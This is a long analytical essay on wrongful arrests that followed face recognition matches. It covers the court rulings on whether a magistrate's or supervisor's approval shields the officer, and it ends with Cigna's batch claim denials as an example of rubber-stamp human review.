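Police arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant in June 2021. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, and no witness picked her out. Her lawyers at the ACLU (2026) described the investigation in a letter to the police chief of Anne Arundel County, one of three counties that had charged her.

An impostor had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at Maryland banks. Sean Adams, an investigator at SunTrust bank, sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that someone on the list ran the image through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph.

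In March 2020 Adams told police in Montgomery County that a reply to his alert had suggested Williams "using facial recognition software." Ten days later he wrote to Detective Kristine Mays in Anne Arundel County that the impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams," but did not mention software. Mays copied the phrase into her police report and then into her application for charges, so a magistrate would have had no reason to suspect that the name came from a face search.

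Mays looked into the match herself and found that Williams had earlier arrests for writing bad checks, and that the photographs from those arrests looked like the woman on the bank's cameras. The arrests gave some reason for interest, but they could not show that Williams had been in Maryland. Comparing the photographs repeated what the software had already done. Garvie told Grid that people and algorithms tend to make the same kind of mistake, confusing people of the same race, sex and age, which makes a second look by a person a poor safeguard.

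Better evidence was available. The records Mays already had connected Williams to Oklahoma and Ohio but not to Maryland, and Williams's Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma during part of the period. One of the fraudulent checks was made out to an unfamiliar name, which apparently nobody investigated.

A Montgomery County detective also wrote, in an email copied to Mays, that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification." The ACLU presents this as a warning that Mays ignored, but according to the dates in its letter, she had applied for charges 12 days earlier, so the email could not have stopped the application. She still had 14 months to check the identification before the arrest.

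Mays may not have known that the lead came from software. If she didn't, automation bias is a poor explanation of what she did, because she was trusting a bank employee. Her department also had no face recognition policy at the time, and a rule that matches be treated only as leads could hardly have helped an officer who didn't know she had one. But nothing else connected Williams to the thefts, and police would have had no reason to look at her without the face recognition search. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

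### Nijeer Parks and the evidence from the scene

The ACLU's letter groups the arrest of Nijeer Parks with Williams's, as cases in which an officer personally compared two photographs after the match. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Parks in 2019 as a robbery suspect. Unlike the detectives in the Williams case, they had physical evidence. According to the Post, which cites documents from Parks's later lawsuit, DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to another potential suspect.

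It is less clear when the police knew this. The Post writes that they arrested Parks "even though" the evidence pointed elsewhere, which suggests they disregarded it. Yu and Wessler write that police didn't wait for the results. The officers relied on the match in both accounts, but disregarding a fingerprint result would be much harder to excuse than not waiting for one, because it would mean putting the match above better evidence.

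Police found Parks through face recognition, and the physical evidence would have led them to someone else, so they probably would not have suspected him without the search. Woodbridge settled his suit for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The Post found no sign that prosecutors ever charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched.

### Jason Killinger's identification cards

In September 2023, a security team stopped Jason Killinger as he left the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. Software had matched his face to that of a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the property. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driver's license that met the federal Real ID standard.

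Officer Richard Jager had an easier question to answer than Shute or Mays did, because Killinger was standing in front of him with his license. Jager, who was new to the job, looked at the documents and then suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. He called his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could confirm who Killinger was. A lead-only policy requires officers to check a match before an arrest, but here police used the arrest to check the match.

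Without the match, Killinger would have been just a customer leaving a casino. He was accused of trespassing, so there was no crime to investigate unless he was the banned man.

According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, that a match required corroboration, and that there was none. He also testified that his department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he had made up to hundreds of such arrests. Jager had attended a face recognition training session since the arrest, so his testimony about what was required may describe what he knew in 2026 better than what he knew in 2023.

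The custom Jager described is better evidence of how police normally behave than the mistake about Killinger. If his account is right, he had been arresting people on the casino's word for some time, and this case came to light because Killinger was carrying proof that the casino was wrong.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

The highest published U.S. count is at least 16. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that Garvie, now at the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, gave this figure in September 2026. The Post counted eight in January 2025. The ACLU counted 14 in April 2026 and, as Reason reports, at least 15 by June.

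The lists differ. The Post includes Jason Vernau, a Miami businessman, but the ACLU's April list omits him, probably because the software had identified him correctly and the mistake lay elsewhere. The ACLU's list also omits Jalil Richardson, whose case became public later, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Florence suit. Adding these three men to the ACLU's 14 names gives 17. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of another innocent man in Jacksonville, under the pseudonym "Nick," who may be one of Garvie's 16.

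Any such count is a minimum, because a wrongful arrest is counted only if someone finds out that police used face recognition. The Post found that only seven states have a law explicitly requiring police to disclose its use. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified," and his lawyer learned of the search from a police report. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), which drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states, concluded that many of the people arrested never learn that police used the software.

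Garvie told Grid that police and prosecutors often see no need to disclose a match to the defense because it is officially only a lead. But the defense needs that information to discover that officers treated the match as more than a lead.

Even the cases that become public can take years to do so. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the ACLU didn't add her to its list until 2026. Some innocent people may also plead guilty, which would make their arrests look like successes. The recent rise in the count could therefore reflect more wrongful arrests, more use of the software, or more lawyers and reporters asking about it.

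### The police reply

Police departments answer that face recognition solves crimes and that careless officers, not matches, cause wrongful arrests. Their best example is the investigation of the January 6, 2021, attack on the U.S. Capitol, in which federal investigators used face recognition along with cell phone location data and social media posts. The cases led to more than 1,200 convictions. According to Reason, Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters said that if a detective offered a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office."

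Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* makes a similar case, and the known failures support it considerably. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* relays the Post's count of the errors in its eight cases. Police relied on problematic witness statements in six, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two.

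Vernau's arrest is the best evidence for the police view. In July 2024 Miami police accused him of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check after running a bank's video through face recognition. The software correctly identified him in the video, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch on the same day. He spent three days in jail. According to his lawyer, police never checked his accounts or the time of the transaction.

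The match was correct, so no improvement in the software would have protected Vernau, and the fault was human. But police had seen him only on video and got his name from the match, so the match was probably a but-for cause of his arrest. Police may be right that an officer was to blame, but that does not show that the match played no part.

Departments also cannot blame all such mistakes on ignorance. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* cites a 2024 ACLU submission on seven wrongful arrests. In at least five of them, police had received explicit warnings that a match is not probable cause.

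### Searches that did not end in a wrongful arrest

To judge how police usually treat a match, researchers would ideally follow many searches from beginning to end. The available figures cover only parts of that process, and several come from Britain, where the law and the databases differ.

Many searches produce nobody to arrest. Only 2% of Police Scotland's searches return a potential match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, and most of Detroit's few searches in 2025 produced no lead. When a search does produce a name, officers sometimes decline to act on it. According to Angela Lipps's lawsuit, police in West Fargo, North Dakota, would not seek charges on an uncorroborated match, while police in neighboring Fargo used the same match in getting a warrant for her.

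London's Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images between April 2024 and March 2025, 2,126 of them through face recognition (New Statesman, 2026). This supports the claim that the software helps police identify suspects, but the figures do not show how many identifications were correct or what officers did next.

New York's police ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The ACLU lists one wrongful arrest by the department that year. These two figures don't establish the risk of a wrongful arrest, because most of the searches may never have led to an arrest and some mistakes may never have come to light. The share of arrests after a match that turned out to be wrong would be more useful, but the report gives no arrest outcomes.

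It does report that a separate unit, the Intelligence Division, marked about a third of its searches in 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review. The department's written requirements were ambiguous, so not all of these were clear violations, but officers could not have counted on a supervisor to catch a bad match.

British police make more than 300,000 searches of stored images a year. The broadest official review comes from the inspectorate that oversees police in England and Wales. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that inspectors found investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting, and that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. In a related government survey of 779 users, roughly a third either thought that a match meets the legal standard for evidence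 of identification, which it does not, or were unsure.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors as finding that officers "relied too heavily" on matches in a small number of cases. This is better evidence of ordinary practice than a list of scandals, because the inspectors examined how forces use the technology rather than starting from its worst results. But many forces kept too little information to evaluate their own searches, which must also have limited what the inspectors could find.

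### What the known failures can show

The Post observed that in every known wrongful arrest, police had not independently connected the person to the crime. This pattern partly reflects the choice of cases, not only how police behave. Good independent evidence usually clears an innocent person, so most innocent people who are arrested will be those for whom nobody looked for such evidence.

Suppose two cities each get 1,000 leads from face recognition, half of them wrong. Detectives in the first city investigate 980 leads properly, clear all the innocent people among them, and make arrests on the match alone in the other 20 cases. Detectives in the second city make an arrest on the match alone every time. If half of the first city's 20 matches are wrong, it arrests 10 innocent people, while the second city arrests 500. Every wrongful arrest in both cities is made on the match alone, so a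 reporter who knew of eight wrongful arrests from each could not tell which city had the more careful detectives.

The 16 known cases therefore can't show that police usually treat a match as an identification, but they do show that a written warning, a supervisor and a lineup can all fail to prevent it. The Post's review of department records, which found uncorroborated arrests in 12 states, is better evidence of how widespread the problem is because its reporters did not start from people who had proved their innocence. Jager's testimony and the British survey also suggest that some officers misunderstand what a match is, rather than knowingly breaking a rule.

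Researchers in the bail studies could measure how often a score changed a decision, but they could rarely tell which defendants were affected. With face recognition, nobody knows how often police rely on a match alone, but the records of a single arrest can show fairly plainly whether they did in that case. Gatlin's name came from the search, and the only other evidence against him came from a witness whom detectives had steered toward his photograph.

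## Do later human steps shield those who relied on a false match?

After Kimberlee Williams complained about her six months in jail, police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, used a version of the sign-off defense. According to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*, the department said that "an independent judicial officer," a district court commissioner, reviews all criminal charges for probable cause.

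Before an arrest, a supervisor, a prosecutor and a magistrate may each approve the warrant request in turn, and a grand jury may later indict. If the case began with a false match, the officer who passed it on can point to everyone who agreed afterwards. US courts do not accept that a magistrate's approval breaks the causal link between the officer and the arrest, but they often treat it as evidence that the officer acted reasonably, which can protect him almost as well.

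### What a wrongly arrested person has to prove

A federal law known as Section 1983 lets people sue police officers for violating their constitutional rights. To win such a suit, an innocent person has to show that police lacked probable cause, not just that she is innocent. Probable cause requires more than mere suspicion but much less than proof of guilt, so police can have it against the wrong person, for example when an honest eyewitness makes a mistake.

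A false-arrest claim is harder to win if police had a warrant. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025) rejected Porcha Woodruff's claims against a Detroit officer. Judge Judith Levy explained that a warrant that looks valid is normally a complete defense to a claim of false arrest. A plaintiff can overcome this defense mainly by showing that the application so clearly lacked probable cause that relying on the warrant was unreasonable, or that the officer obtained it with false statements or misleading omissions.

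Even then, the officer may have qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. This usually means that a court had already ruled on similar facts. Because immunity depends on whether the officer had fair warning, an officer can cause an unlawful arrest and still owe no damages.

Judges and prosecutors have even more protection. A magistrate generally has absolute immunity from damages for issuing a warrant, and so does a prosecutor for deciding to bring charges. If their approval also protected the officer, a person arrested without probable cause might have no individual to sue.

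### *Malley* and *Messerschmidt*

In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a Rhode Island state trooper used a wiretapped call about a party to seek marijuana charges against a couple. A judge signed the warrants and police arrested them, but a grand jury did not indict. The couple sued the trooper. The trial court ruled for him, partly because it thought the judge's decision to issue the warrants broke the causal chain between the trooper's application and the arrests.

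The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in a footnote. It interpreted Section 1983 in light of ordinary injury law, which holds people responsible for the natural consequences of their actions. An arrest is a natural consequence of asking a magistrate for an arrest warrant, so the request remains a cause of the arrest even though the magistrate's approval is also a cause.

The Court also refused to give the trooper absolute immunity. Police Magazine's *Affidavits* explains that qualified immunity protects "all but the plainly incompetent," but officers remain responsible for what they submit. The test is whether a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the application did not establish probable cause. The Court recognized that a busy magistrate might approve a bad application and wanted officers to reduce that risk by using their own judgment first.

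In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Court gave a magistrate's approval more weight. A Los Angeles County detective was looking for a man who had fired a sawed-off shotgun at his former girlfriend. The detective got a warrant to search the home of the man's former foster mother for all firearms and for evidence of gang membership. The family argued that the warrant was far too broad, since police knew which gun they wanted and the shooting was apparently a domestic matter.

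The Court gave the officers immunity. It called a magistrate's approval the clearest sign that officers had acted reasonably, except where no competent officer could have thought a warrant should be issued. The Court also credited the detective for showing the application to his superiors and a prosecutor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that an incompetent officer could now escape liability by finding a supervisor and a magistrate willing to approve his mistake.

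*Messerschmidt* didn't overrule *Malley*, and the two rulings are compatible. *Malley*'s footnote is about cause, while *Messerschmidt* is about whether the officer should have known better. A magistrate's approval can make the officer less blameworthy, but the application is still just as much a cause.

How much a magistrate's signature reduces the officer's blame should depend on what the magistrate knew. If the officer discloses that the name came from a blurry image, that the software also returned 70 other people and that nobody has checked an alibi, a magistrate who still signs has considered the officer's actual grounds and found them sufficient. If the officer writes only that he identified the suspect, the magistrate has approved a much stronger case than the one the officer had.

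### False statements and missing facts

In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can challenge a warrant obtained with false statements. Jerome Franks, a defendant in a rape case, said that a police officer had sworn to conversations with Franks's co-workers that never took place. To succeed, a defendant must show that the officer made a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just carelessly, and that the statement was necessary to establish probable cause.

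Lower courts apply a similar rule to omissions and civil suits. As Levy describes it, a judge removes the false statements, adds the missing facts, and asks whether the corrected application would still establish probable cause. If so, the plaintiff loses, even if the officer lied.

The *Franks* test resembles a but-for test, since the judge changes the application and sees whether the result changes. But the judge asks whether the corrected application would have been legally sufficient, not whether the magistrate would have granted it. A cautious magistrate might have refused it even if it was sufficient. The officer's dishonesty would then have caused the arrest in the ordinary sense, but the test would not show this.

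The rule also has an awkward consequence for face recognition. Because an officer can deliberately leave out only what she knows, one who investigates a match thoroughly and hides what she finds may be more exposed to liability than one who never investigates.

### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, applied these rules to a lawsuit against a police detective in Florence. The fullest account is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial.

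In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent check at a Florence bank, using a Texas license in the name of Ernesto Ramirez. The teller thought the license was fake and refused. Security cameras had a clear view of the man's face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face recognition software, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a picture from a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons not in the record, that the profile was also Osorio's. In the case images, Osorio and the suspect are both Black men with facial hair, but they differ in complexion, features, haircut and head shape.

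Kilmer swore in his criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the man in the video. He did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on January 9, 2025, and he was in custody until he posted bail on January 24. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check.

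Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, a claim that covers being held on charges without probable cause. Kilmer asked Judge Meredith to rule for him before either side had gathered evidence. Meredith refused. He wrote that the Constitution does not allow an arrest based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech.

Without the match, Kilmer's complaint described the crime but contained nothing connecting Osorio to the bank. ID Tech quotes Meredith as finding "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have followed if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. This goes further than the *Franks* test because it concerns what would probably have happened. The magistrate's approval therefore does little to shield Kilmer, who had withheld the fact most likely to change the decision.

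Kilmer relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that an officer does not make a false arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith thought that case was different because nobody in it had accused the officer of misleading a magistrate and the information came from an FBI file. The indictment didn't protect Kilmer either. Meredith reasoned that an officer takes part in the decision to prosecute when he supplies material containing deliberate or reckless falsehoods or omissions.

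The department's policy also counted against Kilmer. It described face recognition as guidance that could not establish probable cause without further investigation, so Meredith thought Kilmer had notice that he could not rely on the software alone. Departments cite such policies in their own defense, but a policy can also be evidence that an individual officer should have known better.

Kilmer argued mainly that he was immune because no court had ruled that a face match alone was insufficient for an arrest. Meredith found the relevant principles in earlier cases on unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements. He also thought the violation was so obvious that Osorio did not need to cite a closely similar case. He compared Kilmer to a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whether each passerby robbed a bank, then tells a magistrate that he used "investigative tools."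 Meredith accepted that face recognition was probably more reliable than the toy, but thought trusting either without question was wrong for much the same reason.

The comparison to a Magic 8 Ball is unfair because the software does carry information about who is in a picture. A strong match on a good image gives an officer some reason to suspect the person. But Meredith's point about disclosure holds even for accurate software, since the magistrate can't judge the strength of the evidence if the officer conceals what it is.

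The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did anything wrong. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a valid claim. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith noted that evidence might show there was more to the investigation than the complaint describes, in which case Kilmer could still receive immunity.

### How Porcha Woodruff's suit ended

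Fifteen months earlier, Levy had reached a different result in Woodruff's case. Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit of the federal appeals courts, so the two judges worked from the same precedent.

Detective LaShauntia Oliver was investigating the carjacking of Laurence Walker. A woman had spent several hours with him before the robbery, and gas station video from the next day appeared to show her. The face search returned 73 candidates. An examiner narrowed them to one, Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. Walker then picked her out of a photo lineup, saying he had seen the woman "in person for multiple hours." A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

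When the case became public, Detroit's police leadership defended the software and criticized the detective. According to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, the department blamed officers' handling of the lineup. But the chief's own point about lookalikes in lineups also implicates the software, since Woodruff was in the lineup only because of the search. The lineup and the match were both but-for causes of her arrest.

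Oliver argued that she was not responsible for the arrest, since a separate fugitive team had carried it out. Levy rejected this because Oliver had led the investigation and sought the warrant. The ruling agrees with *Malley* that officers who act later do not absolve the officer who set the arrest in motion.

Woodruff lost because of what Oliver knew when she wrote the application. Woodruff's lawyer argued that Oliver should have mentioned that the lineup photo was eight years old, that Woodruff had a tattoo on her arm, and that she was eight months pregnant. Levy found no sign that Oliver knew about the pregnancy or the age of the photo. Oliver had a record that listed the tattoo, and she had seen none on the woman in the video. But the record didn't give the tattoo's size or exact position, so Levy thought the omission was negligent at most and not important enough to undermine probable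 cause.

The lawyer also argued that a short drive to Woodruff's house would have cleared her. Levy replied that a judge looks only at what an application contains when assessing whether it shows probable cause, and that the lawyer had cited no applicable law requiring Oliver to investigate further when she knew of no evidence of innocence. The law is least helpful on this point to people whom software has misidentified. Police could easily have discovered that Woodruff was pregnant, but because they did not, her pregnancy could not help her in court.

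Oliver, who had asked for the warrant, realized the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff at the detention center. She testified that she could not simply release Woodruff because "there was a valid warrant." The magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff left on bond that evening, but the charges remained until March 7, nearly three weeks later.

Levy did not decide whether the match had tainted the lineup so badly that police lacked probable cause. The ACLU raised this argument in a supporting brief, but Woodruff's lawyer told the judge that Woodruff was not adopting it, and courts usually decide only arguments the parties make. Levy called the ACLU's points compelling and discussed them at length. In a footnote, she added that Oliver would probably have received immunity anyway, because nobody had cited a case that would have warned Oliver.

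This is hard to reconcile with Meredith's view that no similar case was necessary. But the facts also differ. Oliver had an identification from a victim who had spent hours with the suspect, and courts normally accept an eyewitness as probable cause unless police have reason to doubt him. A reasonable officer could have thought that Walker's choice confirmed the match, even though a lookalike might have fooled him too. If Osorio's account is right, Kilmer had only his own comparison of the pictures, so it is much harder to see what he could have thought confirmed his match.

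Detroit offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides did not agree (Insurance Journal, 2025). The plaintiff's lawyer confirmed that an appeal was under way, according to Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*.

### Who blames whom in the Dillon and Lipps suits

ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) lists three agencies and two officers as defendants in Robert Dillon's suit. Jacksonville Beach police investigated the attempted luring of a child at a McDonald's, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the face search, and the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the system. Pinellas blames any officer who made an arrest on the match alone. Jacksonville's sheriff has said that a match is not probable cause. Both agencies thus direct blame to the Jacksonville Beach police, who obtained a warrant from a judge.

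The warrant was based on the match and on a restaurant employee who picked Dillon from a lineup, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). In its amended complaint, the ACLU alleges that the software's result was unreliable and tainted the lineup, the argument Woodruff's lawyer declined to make.

Dillon's lawyers also have a stronger basis than Woodruff's did for arguing that police knew of evidence in his favor. They allege that the restaurant's manager had recognized the suspect as a regular customer, while Dillon lived about 300 miles away. They also allege that the investigating officer searched license plate records and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. According to WUWF, Dillon also told an officer by phone that police had the wrong man and that he had a scar from his hairline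 to his nose.

None of this proves that Dillon was innocent, since he could have traveled in another car and guilty people also deny crimes. But if the officer knew these facts and deliberately left them out of the application, a judge could add them back and decide whether probable cause remained.

The lawsuit also alleges that police never asked the restaurant for records of the suspect's order. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the suspect was collecting an order placed in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account name and a payment record. These records would have been excellent independent evidence, but on Levy's reasoning, failing to request them would not invalidate the warrant. Dillon would do better to emphasize what the officer already knew. A federal court in Florida is not bound by Levy's ruling and could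 disagree.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective over a bank fraud case. Her criminal defense attorney, Jay Greenwood, said that detectives looked at her social media pages after the facial recognition match and "did not do any other investigation" before her arrest, according to Fox News' *Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says*. She was held from July 14, 2025, until around Christmas Eve.

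Fargo's police chief, Travis Stefonowicz, has since told Fox News that his department's review found that Tennessee authorities had held Lipps on a probation violation and notified the sheriff's office in Fargo's county on October 20 that she had waived extradition. If so, about 14 of her 23 weeks in custody passed before that notice. Greenwood says that Tennessee held her as a fugitive from North Dakota.

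The chief's account could reduce Fargo's responsibility for the length of her detention, but the match remains a cause of the arrest. The Fargo warrant was a but-for cause of her weeks in Tennessee custody if officials there acted on the violation only because the warrant had brought her into custody, but not if they would have jailed her for the violation anyway.

Lipps may have one legal advantage over Woodruff. Woodruff's lawyer quoted an Eighth Circuit case, *Kuehl v. Burtis* (1999), for the principle that police lack probable cause when "a minimal further investigation would have exonerated the suspect." Levy found no sign that the Sixth Circuit had adopted this principle. North Dakota is in the Eighth Circuit, where federal judges must follow *Kuehl*. But the officer in *Kuehl* arrested someone without a warrant and ignored plain evidence of innocence, so a court might not extend the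 principle to a detective who had a warrant and failed to look for such evidence.

### The Cleveland search warrant

Innocent people bring most damages suits over face recognition. A criminal defendant can challenge a warrant whether or not he is guilty, and if he succeeds, the judge may suppress the evidence police found using it.

Qeyeon Tolbert, who faces a murder charge in Cleveland, made such a challenge. Police found the body of Blake Story in February 2024. Five days after the murder, a store's security camera filmed a man, and an intelligence center ran his image through Clearview AI, software that searches billions of pictures from social media and mugshot sites. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, the result led police to Tolbert, and a detective obtained a warrant to search his apartment. Tolbert's lawyer said the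 results came with a disclaimer against using them in court or in court filings.

The ACLU of Ohio says that police concealed their reliance on face recognition from the judge who issued the warrant. Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues argue in *State v. Tolbert*, a brief supporting Tolbert, that the detective presented the match as a positive identification. They would remove that claim under *Franks*, and they argue that what remains is too little to justify searching one particular apartment in a building with several.

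The trial judge suppressed the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Scrutinize Facial Recognition Tech in Warrant, Ohio Court Orders* reports that the appeals court sent the case back because the judge had not properly stated his reasons. The appeals court did not endorse the warrant or rule that the match was worthless. The case appears to have returned to the appeals court by April 2026, when NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defense lawyers, filed a brief there.

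In Tolbert's case, whether the match was accurate is a separate question from whether the officer was honest about it. The software may have identified the right man, but the judge who issued the warrant could not weigh the result properly without knowing where it came from. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors can often use evidence from a defective warrant if police reasonably relied on the warrant, so the judge's approval has a protective effect much like the one in *Messerschmidt*. An officer who misled the judge deliberately or recklessly does not get this protection.

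Suppression is also easier to seek in time, because a defendant who learns of the search before trial can challenge it at once. The Spokesman-Review reports that Kimberlee Williams did not learn for years that face recognition had led police to her, and by then the three-year deadline for suing had passed. Neither remedy helps much if the person never learns of the search.

### Agencies and vendors that supply matches

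An officer who deceives a magistrate about a match cannot rely on the magistrate's approval. *Malley* and *Franks* had largely settled this rule before police used face recognition, and *Osorio* applies the rule to software. Courts have not settled whether a match and a lineup together provide probable cause when the officer has been honest about both. Levy left that question open, and settlements such as Robert Williams's bind a department but set no precedent.

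These rulings settle even less about police agencies. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) it is not liable just because an employee violated someone's rights. The plaintiff must show that a city policy or custom, or seriously inadequate training, caused the violation. Woodruff agreed to drop Detroit from her suit in 2024, so Levy never considered whether the city was liable.

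A lead-only policy therefore helps the city, which can say that the officer broke its rules, and hurts the officer, because the plaintiff can say that he knew them. This is fair if the department enforces the policy. If officers routinely ignore it and supervisors know, their practice may count as a custom. The Reno officer's testimony that his department customarily accepted a casino's matches is the kind of evidence a plaintiff would need.

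An agency that only supplies the match has a stronger argument that it didn't cause the arrest than the officer who seeks the warrant. *Malley* held the trooper responsible because an arrest naturally follows from asking for one. A supplier who sends a name and warns against making an arrest based on it has asked for further investigation. That argument weakens if the supplier knows that its users often ignore the warning. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* points to a second wrongful arrest that followed a search of the Pinellas system, but it became public only in 2026, so it can't show what Pinellas knew when Dillon's match came back in 2023.

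How a supplier presents a result could also matter. The police report in Dillon's case gave the match as 93%, according to Reason. A similarity score measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person, but an officer could easily read 93% as near certainty. If a system displays the score without making this clear, its operator has some responsibility for the misunderstanding.

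Software companies are even further removed, and Dillon's suit does not name one as a defendant. Section 1983 covers people who act with government authority, so a plaintiff would usually have to sue a private vendor on other grounds, such as negligence or a defective product. A federal court has let a job applicant's discrimination suit against a hiring software vendor proceed, but under employment law. Clearview's disclaimer told police not to use its results in court filings, which would help the company answer a claim over an arrest, and Tolbert's lawyers are using the same disclaimer against the police.

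## How closely do reviewers check recommendations in insurance, domestic violence and child welfare cases?

Courts give weight to a magistrate's approval partly because they assume that she considered the evidence. Insurers, police forces and welfare agencies ask the public to assume the same about their reviewers. Whether a reviewer checks a recommendation seems to depend on how much time she has, what other information she can see, whether she can reject it and what happens to her if she does.

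### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary." A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, signed the denial letter. She rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

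Her claims had come through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." Cigna keeps a list of which illnesses it accepts as reasons for certain tests and treatments. Software compares each claim with the list and flags any mismatch, and a medical director then signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors see no patient records when they sign.

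Over two months, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to the company's internal records. That comes to about 100 hours for all the doctors together. Cigna allowed far longer for other reviews, with a listed time of four minutes for a prior authorization (a request to approve care in advance), according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At four minutes each, the 121,000 denials by van Terheyden's reviewer would have taken more than 8,000 hours.

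Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A spokesperson repeated the point about payment in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. But software that pays some claims quickly can also reject others quickly, and Cigna declined to explain what its doctors did before signing. The company also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so a patient receives a bill but doesn't go without care, which is a fair point about how serious the harm is but not about its cause.

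Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx at Cigna, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, but said the system only picks out claims that Cigna has a right to deny. If he is right, a doctor who read every file would reject the same claims.

Van Terheyden's appeal gives this argument some support. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial, saying he had no earlier record of a vitamin D deficiency, though such a record would almost certainly have required a test. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. So a Cigna doctor who did consider the case reached the same bad result as the software.

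However, the realistic alternative to PxDx was paying small claims without looking at them, which Cigna had found cheaper because processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It was then paying every claim for the test, and its officials estimated that the change would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year, saving about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. If the estimate was roughly right, thousands of denials a year would not have happened without the list, and the doctors who signed them authorized them while exercising very little judgment.

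Patients can appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so after a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would not be appealed. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers raised this concern in a letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, and cited figures in which about 80% of a group of prior authorization denials were overturned. We can't use that figure to estimate how many PxDx denials were wrong, because it covers a different kind of denial, as she acknowledged, and because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

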